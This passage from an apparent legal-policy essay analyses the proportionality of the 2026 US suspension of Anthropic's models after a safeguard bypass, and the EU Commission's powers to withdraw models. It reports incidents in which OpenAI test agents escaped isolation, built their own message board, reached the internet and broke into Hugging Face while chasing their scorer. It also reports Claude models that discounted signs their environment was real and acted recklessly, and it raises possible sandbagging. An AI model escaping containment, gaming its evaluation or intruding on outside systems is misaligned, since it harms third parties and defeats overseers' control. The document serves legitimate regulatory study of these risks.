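Officials and their allies publicly cited the safeguard problem as the reason for the order. Press reports gave a second reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026) lists this among the reported causes, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) traces it to one unnamed source of the news outlet Semafor. Nobody has published evidence of such access. The suspicion may concern a South Korean telecommunications company in Project Glasswing. The company named in the press denied any link to China, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had cut off a telecommunications company weeks earlier, soon after the government asked. Anthropic says the White House never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the bypass.

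### The government's case and Anthropic's

The government's case could start from Anthropic's own warning in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was therefore safe to publish only if its safeguards held, and a partner that both sides trusted had got past them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or take the model down and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

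Officials also had some reason to doubt Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. Outsiders had gained access to the restricted model in April, and the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for a fast and sweeping suspension that leaves the technical merits for later. A company can put a model back online, but a successful attack on a bank may be irreversible.

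Anthropic answers that its safeguards had mostly held. Before the release, the American and British governments, private testers and its own staff had attacked them for thousands of hours, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's method was narrow and turned up minor, known flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argues that every safeguard in the industry has gaps like this, so the same standard would stop almost every new release.

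Anthropic also objects to the procedure. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said it had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. By this account, the government phoned at 1 pm on the Friday, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat. But an official told Axios that the two sides had been talking since early that day. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, although the testing procedure in that order was voluntary.

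Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model under a statute with a clear and fair process. Congress has not passed one, and Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that American law sets no threshold for blocking a model.

### Does a nationality bar suit the danger?

No European court reviewed the order. An American customer, the software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to set it aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling is publicly known. To apply the European test, suppose that a European authority had issued the same order on the same evidence.

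The order's legal basis was doubtful, so it might have failed before the four steps began, as the facial recognition in Cardiff did. The Harvard Law Review doubts that letting someone send a model questions and get answers is an export, because that person never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but is also unsure that it covers remote use.

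Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but nationality is a poor guide to who might carry one out. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, while Legion's programmers in Canada posed no threat. The nationality bar fits the suspicion about China better, but Anthropic already blocked access from China, and an authority that distrusts one partner can have that partner removed. The think tank R Street argues more generally that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints.

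The order would still pass the suitability step because it kept everyone from using the bypass, but it did so only because its effect was much broader than its wording. The Garante's limit on data processing had a similar effect on ChatGPT. In such cases, a court should judge the measure by what the company will foreseeably have to do to comply. Otherwise, an authority could shut down a whole service and have to justify only the narrow rule it wrote.

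Commerce could have found out the order's real effect by asking Anthropic whether it knew its users' nationality. Lutnick may have wanted a complete shutdown. When Amodei told him that evening that Anthropic could no longer offer the model, Lutnick replied "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If Lutnick did want a shutdown, the nationality bar was just the legal form of a suspension, and the government would have to justify cutting off Americans too.

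### Which milder measures were available?

Several milder measures existed, and some would have taken no time at all. The timing in the third row is an estimate.

| Milder measure | How soon | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspected partner from Project Glasswing | Apparently done weeks earlier | Access by a China-linked group |
| Suspend Fable 5 but leave Mythos 5 with vetted partners | The same evening | The bypass |
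| Send far more of Fable 5's coding requests to a weaker model | Hours or days | The bypass |
| Exempt Anthropic's own foreign staff | The same evening | None directly, but it speeds up the repair |
| Train a new classifier while Fable 5 stays online | 18 days at most | The bypass |

Neither reason for the order easily justifies suspending both models on its own. Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that kept the public from using Fable 5's full abilities. Mythos 5's partners already had many of those abilities with the government's knowledge, so the bypass was no reason to cut them off. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos was a reason to check the partners, but hardly a reason to take Fable 5 from the public. Only the two reasons together could justify the whole order, and the evidence for Chinese access was very thin.

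Officials would answer that they had tried a milder measure by asking Anthropic to fix or pause Fable 5. If Anthropic refused, they had some reason not to rely on its promise of a better filter, just as California's DMV had stopped relying on Cruise's reports. But even without Anthropic's cooperation, they could have left Mythos 5 out of the letter or exempted the company's engineers from the start. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed for the repair. Lutnick exempted those employees, along with the foreign staff of approved organisations, on 26 June, two weeks after the letter, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

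### What defenders and other users lost

Ordinary users probably lost less than Italians did when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but they had used it for three days at most and could still use the company's older models. Some businesses lost more. Legion called its loss "existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors, though nobody has measured such losses.

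The loss to security matters more for the balancing step, because security was also the government's aim. Companies had been using Mythos to repair flaws before attackers could find them. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They also wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. This weakens the case for the order, since attackers had other tools, but it also means defenders could fall back on those tools.

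The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access because of the order in the middle of an evaluation that could have shown whether the order was needed. Britain asked for an exemption, and an American official called the idea "completely illogical", according to press reports that thezvi quotes.

### Reasons that a court cannot see

Commerce does not normally publish letters like Lutnick's. It has used them mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and never before to bar every foreigner from a product. The leaked letter didn't help much because it left out the government's reasons.

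The Court of Justice of the European Union has dealt with secret evidence mainly in cases about frozen assets. In *Kadi II* (C-584/10 P, 2013), it accepted that an authority may withhold evidence from the person concerned for security reasons. But the authority must be ready to show the evidence to the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it refuses, they rule on the material they have. *Fulmen* (C-280/12 P), decided later that year, concerned an Iranian company whose assets the Council had frozen for allegedly installing electrical equipment at a secret nuclear site. The Council cited confidentiality and produced no proof, so the company won.

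Under this approach, a court reviewing the order could weigh Amazon's report, Anthropic's tests and the opinion of Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who had read the report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. The court would give the suspicion about China no weight unless the government gave the judges evidence to support it. The government could therefore lose the case if it had good secret evidence but withheld it from the court.

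Secrecy also makes it hard to dispel suspicion of a hidden motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the new order. Sacks denied any connection, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. EU courts annul a measure for misuse of power if the authority adopted it for a purpose other than the stated one, but they require objective evidence, and Hegseth's approval of the order would not be enough.

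The government could have given useful reasons without publishing the technique or otherwise helping attackers. It could have named the kind of safeguard that failed, the dangerous ability it thought the failure exposed, and what Anthropic had to do to end the suspension.

### An over-reaction or a sound suspension?

The suspension is easiest to defend as a decision made on the Friday evening. Officials knew that a competent team had got past a safeguard within days, but not what else the same method would unlock. Amazon's example involved easy flaws, which left open whether the method would also work on hard ones. A simple calculation shows why even a small doubt can justify a short stop. Suspending is worthwhile as long as

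p × H > C

where p is the probability that the bypass exposes seriously dangerous abilities, H is the expected harm per day if it does and the model stays online, and C is the daily cost of the suspension. If H is 100 times C, the authority should suspend at any probability above 1%. An official who had just seen the bypass work could reasonably have put p higher than that.

The same calculation also limits how long the suspension can last, because p was fairly easy to investigate. Testers could have taken flaws that only Mythos can find and checked whether the bypass let Fable 5 find them too, as thezvi also proposed. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had testers who could do this. A few days of work would probably have moved p well above or well below 1%.

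Critics can fairly object that the government should have done some of this before acting, as *Pfizer* requires. Officials apparently had most of Friday to test the bypass, but no government test before the order is publicly known. Anthropic says CAISI later agreed that even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That judgement came too late to count against a decision made on 12 June, but it suggests that an earlier test would have found the same.

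Suspending only Fable 5 for a weekend of testing would probably have passed all four steps. Cutting off Mythos 5's vetted partners probably would not have, because the government could have exempted them without any risk from the bypass. Fable 5's suspension also became harder to defend with each week that the government gave neither reasons nor test results.

### A return in stages

Perez describes the models' return as "sequenced and conditioned on evidence" and finds that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this stage. The evidence was of a different kind at each step:

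| Date | Who regained access | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations with their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign staff (Mythos 5 only) | Commerce had approved a list of users, and Anthropic had promised to work with it on future releases |
| 30 June and 1 July | The public worldwide (Fable 5) | A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI had tested it |

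The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could check a hundred organisations by name, which it couldn't do with the public. Once an authority can identify users who pose little danger, it no longer needs to keep them cut off. A staged return lets it repeat the necessity step at each stage with better information, and limits the damage if it relaxes the measure too early. Lutnick reserved the right to tighten the controls again "should circumstances change", according to the letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

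The evidence for Fable 5's return was better than that for Mythos 5's. Anthropic gave a figure for its new safeguard and let government testers check it, which xAI had failed to do for Grok in Amsterdam. But the figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how the safeguard would handle others. For Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

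Commerce also published no conditions in advance, whereas the Garante gave OpenAI nine. Officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. That amounts to the zero-risk standard the court ruled out in *Pfizer*, and Anthropic says no developer can meet it. Two weeks later the government accepted a filter that stops one known technique almost every time.

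The new filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, so users now face a small restriction with no end date instead of a complete suspension. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that would grade a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same.

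The episode also changed how OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company said it would at first offer the model only to partners approved by the government. The public release followed in July. A delayed release disrupts users less than a withdrawal, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But OpenAI was complying with a request, so there was no order to challenge in court.

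## Runaway OpenAI agents and the European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The American government took two models offline in June 2026 over a weakness that had caused no reported harm. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and can act on other computers. The European Commission has had the power to take a model off the EU market since August, but it has only asked the companies questions.

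### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Perez, they found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

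*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists two more incidents. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Six days later, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software for the programming language Ruby.

By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and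 The Indian Express reported in August and September.

These incidents point to two dangers. One is that laboratories don't contain their tests properly, which better isolation would fix. The other is that a model that attacks a real company during a test might do the same while working for a customer. A power to withdraw models from the market is useful mainly against the second danger, but all of this evidence comes from tests.

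### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers, mainly companies it had not yet been in informal contact with.

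On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's management had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a provider has little legal reason to wait.

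Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies information requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that in its first requests the Office asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

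Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, while the Commission said it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted either company's models.

### The powers in order

National authorities use Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act against individual systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has its own set of powers:

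| Article | Power | What the Commission or its experts need |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Experts alert the AI Office | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A need for them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93(1)(b) | Require the provider to reduce a risk | A "serious and substantiated concern" resulting from an evaluation |
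| 93(1)(c) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Only that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach, or a refusal to cooperate |

The experts sit on the Act's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, their alert must give facts and reasons, and it lets the Commission use its other powers to assess the matter. The Commission can also start an assessment without an alert. The European Commission's *Article 91*, on documents, sets the lowest threshold because the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

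An evaluation goes much further. *Article 92* lets the AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, examine a model and access its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that the Commission can ask for every level of access the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators. These powers largely remove the advantage a company can gain by keeping its evidence secret, as the facial recognition supplier NEC did.

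Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, *Article 93* lets the European Commission make the offer binding and end the matter. A binding commitment is usually milder than an order, and the provider knows best what it can build quickly. But the provider chooses what to offer, so the Commission should have its own test results before it accepts.

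Under Article 93, the European Commission can only "request" measures, but a provider that refuses risks a fine. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing it, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The prospect of a fine can therefore deter refusal, but a fine can't stop a dangerous model within days.

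### What counts as a "serious and substantiated concern"

This threshold can be met before anyone is harmed, because the concern is about a risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones. "Substantiated" probably means roughly what the court in *Pfizer* meant by "adequately backed up by the scientific data". Article 93 requires no particular probability, so the Commission could apply the sliding scale.

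For a group of agents to spread beyond their provider's control and disable hospitals and power grids, they would have to do at least five things: leave their assigned environment, coordinate, break into outside systems, keep running there after the provider tries to stop them, and cause large-scale damage. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that the first three can happen when safeguards are reduced. It is much weaker evidence for the last two, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

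In *Pfizer*, a plausible mechanism with partial evidence for most of its steps was enough, so the Commission would not need to observe all five steps. But it should test the version that customers use. If that version left its environment and attacked others with its ordinary safeguards on, and kept going after being told to stop, the concern would very probably be substantiated. If it did these things only with the safeguards reduced, the case would depend on how easily a customer could get around the safeguards.

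The concern must also arise from an Article 92 evaluation. An incident report alone is not enough, even if it describes a successful attack, though evaluators can presumably use it. This rule makes sense when the danger is theoretical, but it causes a delay when the model has already demonstrated the danger.

The separate power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no explicit evaluation requirement. On a plain reading, the Commission could withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a better filter. A court would hardly accept this in an ordinary case, because the Commission could not explain why a filter would work less well than withdrawal if nobody had tested the model. The lack of a requirement is more useful in an emergency, when an evaluation would take too long.

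### Interim measures on an uncertain legal basis

For emergencies, Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. Three conditions apply:

- the matter is urgent;
- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers;
- the provider appears, at first sight, to have infringed the Act (a prima facie infringement).

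This is broader than the power the Commission did not use against Grok, which requires a danger to a platform's users. Damage to Hugging Face's systems would count even if Hugging Face were not OpenAI's customer.

But the power applies "before opening proceedings". On a literal reading, the Commission would lose the power by opening the formal investigations that Bloomberg expects, and would then have to rely on Article 93. A court might read the phrase more broadly, since urgent action can also become necessary during an investigation. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to fine the provider for the underlying infringement.

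The legal basis is doubtful too. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. A provider could argue that a power to block a product is more than a detail, since lawmakers put the corresponding power for online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself.

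The Commission could reasonably respond by citing *Camera Care* (792/79 R, 1980), in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its power to end infringements would otherwise have been ineffective. Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model, so Article 5(3) arguably just sets out how to do so quickly. No ruling on the question is publicly known, and the Commission would be safer if it could base an urgent order on Article 93 as well.

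### When the provider has broken no rule

Articles 92 and 93 of the Act let the Commission act against a dangerous model even when its provider has complied with the Act. The Commission may evaluate a model simply to investigate a systemic risk, and may then require the provider to reduce the risk or restrict the model. It can fine the provider for refusing. This process is slower than interim measures, but those require an apparent infringement and so can't be used against a compliant provider.

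The gap is narrower than it looks, because Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A provider that leaves a serious danger in place has often broken this rule. The case is harder when the provider follows the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code from 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Its safety chapter covers cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model, and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Because a provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies, the Commission will struggle to find even an apparent infringement if the provider has done everything in the Code and the model still turns out to be dangerous.

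OpenAI and Anthropic have a further defence because their models were being tested. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets this to mean that models used only for research are exempt. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that term means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape.

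On the other side, Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its use, and the European Commission's *Recital 115* expects providers to report serious incidents that development causes. Those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The best way to reconcile the provisions is probably to make the duties depend on whether the model is on the market. Once it is, its provider has to manage the risks from developing it further, and the Commission can use a test from before its release as evidence about it. A model that a company uses only internally stays outside the Act, however dangerous it is, so the Commission could not withdraw it from the market.

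### Rules for the companies' own agents

OpenAI also sells products built on its own models, and the July 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to act against these as AI systems. The office may investigate when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and must notify a country's national authority before it restricts or withdraws a system in that country, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If it finds a breach, it can order measures and impose penalties for each day the company fails to comply.

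Under Article 75c, these daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. At that rate, a company would have to disobey for 219 days to owe as much as a single fine of 3% of annual turnover under Article 101. The daily penalty is still better at enforcing an urgent order, because the amount owed grows until the company obeys.

The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases in October and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies would see confidential evidence only through outside advisers. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, broadly supports the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement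 Proceedings* (2026), but asks for better protection of third parties who supply information. This request is sensible for agent incidents, where the victim may have evidence that the provider lacks.

An order against a company's own product would not apply to other firms that build agents on the same model. To reach those firms, the Commission needs to use its powers over the model itself.

### How much testing is proportionate?

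The Commission also has to justify the burden that an evaluation imposes. The AI Office held workshops on this, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) present the results in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the Office but write in a personal capacity.

They call an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. They consider it necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with a smaller burden, which includes computing costs, staff time and intrusion into the provider's business. In the balancing step, they consider whether the extra information from a more demanding evaluation justifies the added burden, given the model's risk and the provider's size.

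Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Carry out various tasks under conditions closer to those of human experts | Higher |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws in a larger and more varied collection | Apparently highest |

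All three can pass the necessity step, because each provides a level of information that the others can't provide with less burden. An authority could start with the first, since a model that clearly fails even with that much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so the authority would then move to a harder test.

This is a good method for deciding how much to test, but the agent incidents expose two weaknesses. First, failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and the Hugging Face agents focused more on the scorer than on the task. No one has shown that they scored low on purpose, but evaluators would have to rule this out. Second, Mougan and colleagues count the burden on providers and users but not the danger to outsiders. A realistic hacking test needs capable agents and realistic tools, and in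 July this put Hugging Face at risk. Better containment makes a test more expensive, but proportionality should not be used to justify spending less on it.

### An order against unsupervised agents

Suppose the Commission places a three-month restriction on one model sold in the EU. The model may still answer questions and write code, but a person has to approve each action it takes on an outside computer system. Customers who run it in a closed network are exempt.

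To pass the suitability test, the order has to aim at stopping customers' agents from breaking into other people's systems. It would fail the test if it aimed to prevent escapes from tests, because the provider runs those in its own laboratory and would continue to do so. The order would only partly stop the break-ins, since an agent started in Texas can still attack a server in Munich. If Europeans start a fifth of the agents and the agents' targets don't depend on where their users live, the order prevents at most a fifth of the attacks on European organisations.

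Several milder measures are available:

| Milder measure | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A binding commitment to isolate tests | Escapes from the laboratory | Does not affect customers' agents |
| A limit on how many agents work together | Attacks by hundreds of agents | A single agent can also break in |
| Monitoring, with a duty to stop intrusions | Long attacks | OpenAI took four days to recognise its own agents |
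| The provider's voluntary pause | Dangers from the next model | Leaves current models on sale |

The last row refers to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

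None of this replaces a restriction on a model that customers already use. But if the Commission wanted to keep Anthropic's next model off the market, the release pause would do that while it lasted, and an order would be hard to call necessary. Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, but the Commission could make it a binding commitment whose end depends on independent tests of the filters. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed an earlier proposal by Amodei to place outside evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI committed to doing so. These evaluators could check whether a milder measure works, which would make it easier for the Commission to accept one.

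Balancing depends on how much of the danger the order removes. The calculation for Fable 5 compared the probability of serious danger times the daily harm (p × H) with the daily cost of the measure (C). This order prevents only a share s of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if

p × H × s > C

If H is again 100 times C, setting s at one fifth raises the threshold from 1% to 5%. The threshold would fall again if the provider responded by changing the model worldwide, as companies sometimes do when keeping separate versions is too much trouble.

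On the public evidence of early December 2026, the order would probably fail the proportionality test, most likely on necessity, because nobody has published tests showing that the version customers use behaves like the agents in the incidents, or that monitoring cannot control it. This resembles Biblis, where the ministry stopped a reactor first and planned to examine it afterwards. The link between the incidents and the restricted product is closer here than at Biblis if the model on sale is the one involved, but the Commission has had months to investigate, which weakens any claim that it must act before testing. If ENISA or the AI Office found the same behaviour with ordinary safeguards on, a three-month restriction would very probably pass.

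Lifting the restriction would require more than a series of test runs without an intrusion. If European customers start a million agent tasks a day, 300 such runs would, by the rule of three, still be consistent with up to 10,000 intrusions a day. Lowering that limit to three a day would take a million runs without an intrusion. Testers would learn more from a smaller number of tests that give the model a strong incentive to leave its environment, and from checking whether it stops when someone tells it to.

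## What the cases share and where the test reacts too little

The table compares what each authority or court knew, what it did and how long it took. Courts have applied a proportionality test only to virginiamycin, Biblis and SyRI, so for the other AI cases the fifth column gives the step that would probably decide a challenge.

| Case | Evidence at the time | Measure | Speed | Deciding step | Later facts suggest |
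|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginiamycin | Plausible route to patients, partly tested | Ban | 11 months after Denmark's ban | Necessity | Unclear |
| Biblis reactors | A disaster in Japan, no study of the plant | Three-month stop | One week | Legal conditions, before the four steps | Too much, though parliament then closed both |
| CERN's collider | A warning that most physicists rejected | None | None | None, for lack of a coherent warning | About right |
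| SyRI | Secret model, no known error rate | End of the system | Six years after it got a legal basis | Balancing | Too late |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Missing notices, no age check | Four-week block | Four months after launch | Necessity | Probably too much |
| Cruise, August | Several unrelated failures | Half the fleet | One day after a crash | Necessity | Too little |
| Cruise, October | A dragged pedestrian, a company the regulator distrusted | Suspension | Three weeks after the accident | Necessity | About right |
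| Grok | Millions of images, failed fixes | Court ban | Three months | Necessity | Too little, too late |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One narrow bypass, a thin suspicion | Suspension | About a day | Necessity | Too much for Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's agents | Intrusions during tests | Questions to the company | No order in over four months | Necessity | Unclear |

Necessity is the deciding question in seven of the ten rows, usually because nobody had measured how well a milder option would work. How quickly restrictions came had little to do with the size of the danger. The weakness in Fable 5 had hurt nobody but led to a suspension within about a day, while Grok's victims waited three months for a ban.

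The last column relies on hindsight, which is unfair to some authorities. A measure is an under-reaction only if it was weaker or later than the evidence at the time supported. In August 2023, for example, California's regulator had no sign of the fault that later caused a vehicle to drag a pedestrian. By that standard, the response to Grok is the only clear under-reaction in the table, and the response to SyRI is probably one too. None of the cases involved a catastrophe that an order could have prevented, so they don't show directly how the test would work in such a case.

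### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set 80 aside to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. The models recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was possible but did not exist, they also recorded whether what was missing was a technology or a legal authority.

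In 972 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew or halted their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34, and a built-in technical cutoff worked in 32. Agencies and courts together stopped the system in about 8% of all incidents.

The models did not find a single incident in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 it was possible but absent, and what was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

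| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision showed the same pattern as physical harm, with technology missing in 30 of their 35 cases. They were also the most likely to be stopped, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for simple tools, though the two models often classified a system's autonomy differently.

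The coding is uncertain in other ways too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on feasibility. He rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. The legal shares in the table also depend on a rule he set in advance, which treats deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. A reader who thinks the real problem is that no filter can reliably catch such content would move many of these cases to the technical column.

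The 80% is the share of recorded incidents without a stop, not the share in which authorities under-reacted. A withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child, who was bruised and scraped. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. An incident is also counted this way if the company only installed a better filter, even if that was the proportionate response. The database also misses many successes, because a danger that someone stops quietly rarely makes the news.

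More importantly, Perez did not code how likely or how large the harm had looked beforehand, and whether a response was an under-reaction depends on both. He also did not code why authorities held back. Where an authority had no legal power to stop a system, proportionality cannot be the reason, because there was nothing to weigh. The test could have deterred someone mainly in the 340 incidents where a means of stopping the system existed but was not used, and these include companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to. His data therefore suggest that missing powers and missing technology are a bigger obstacle than judicial restraint. They provide very little evidence about catastrophes, because nearly all the incidents involve harms such as deepfakes, biased decisions and false information. A system resisted an attempt to stop it in only two of the 1,213 incidents.

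### A scale that ends at four

To see how the test could fail in a catastrophic case, it helps to write the balancing step as arithmetic. Critics had called balancing arbitrary. In reply, the German legal theorist Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expressed it as a fraction, the weight formula:

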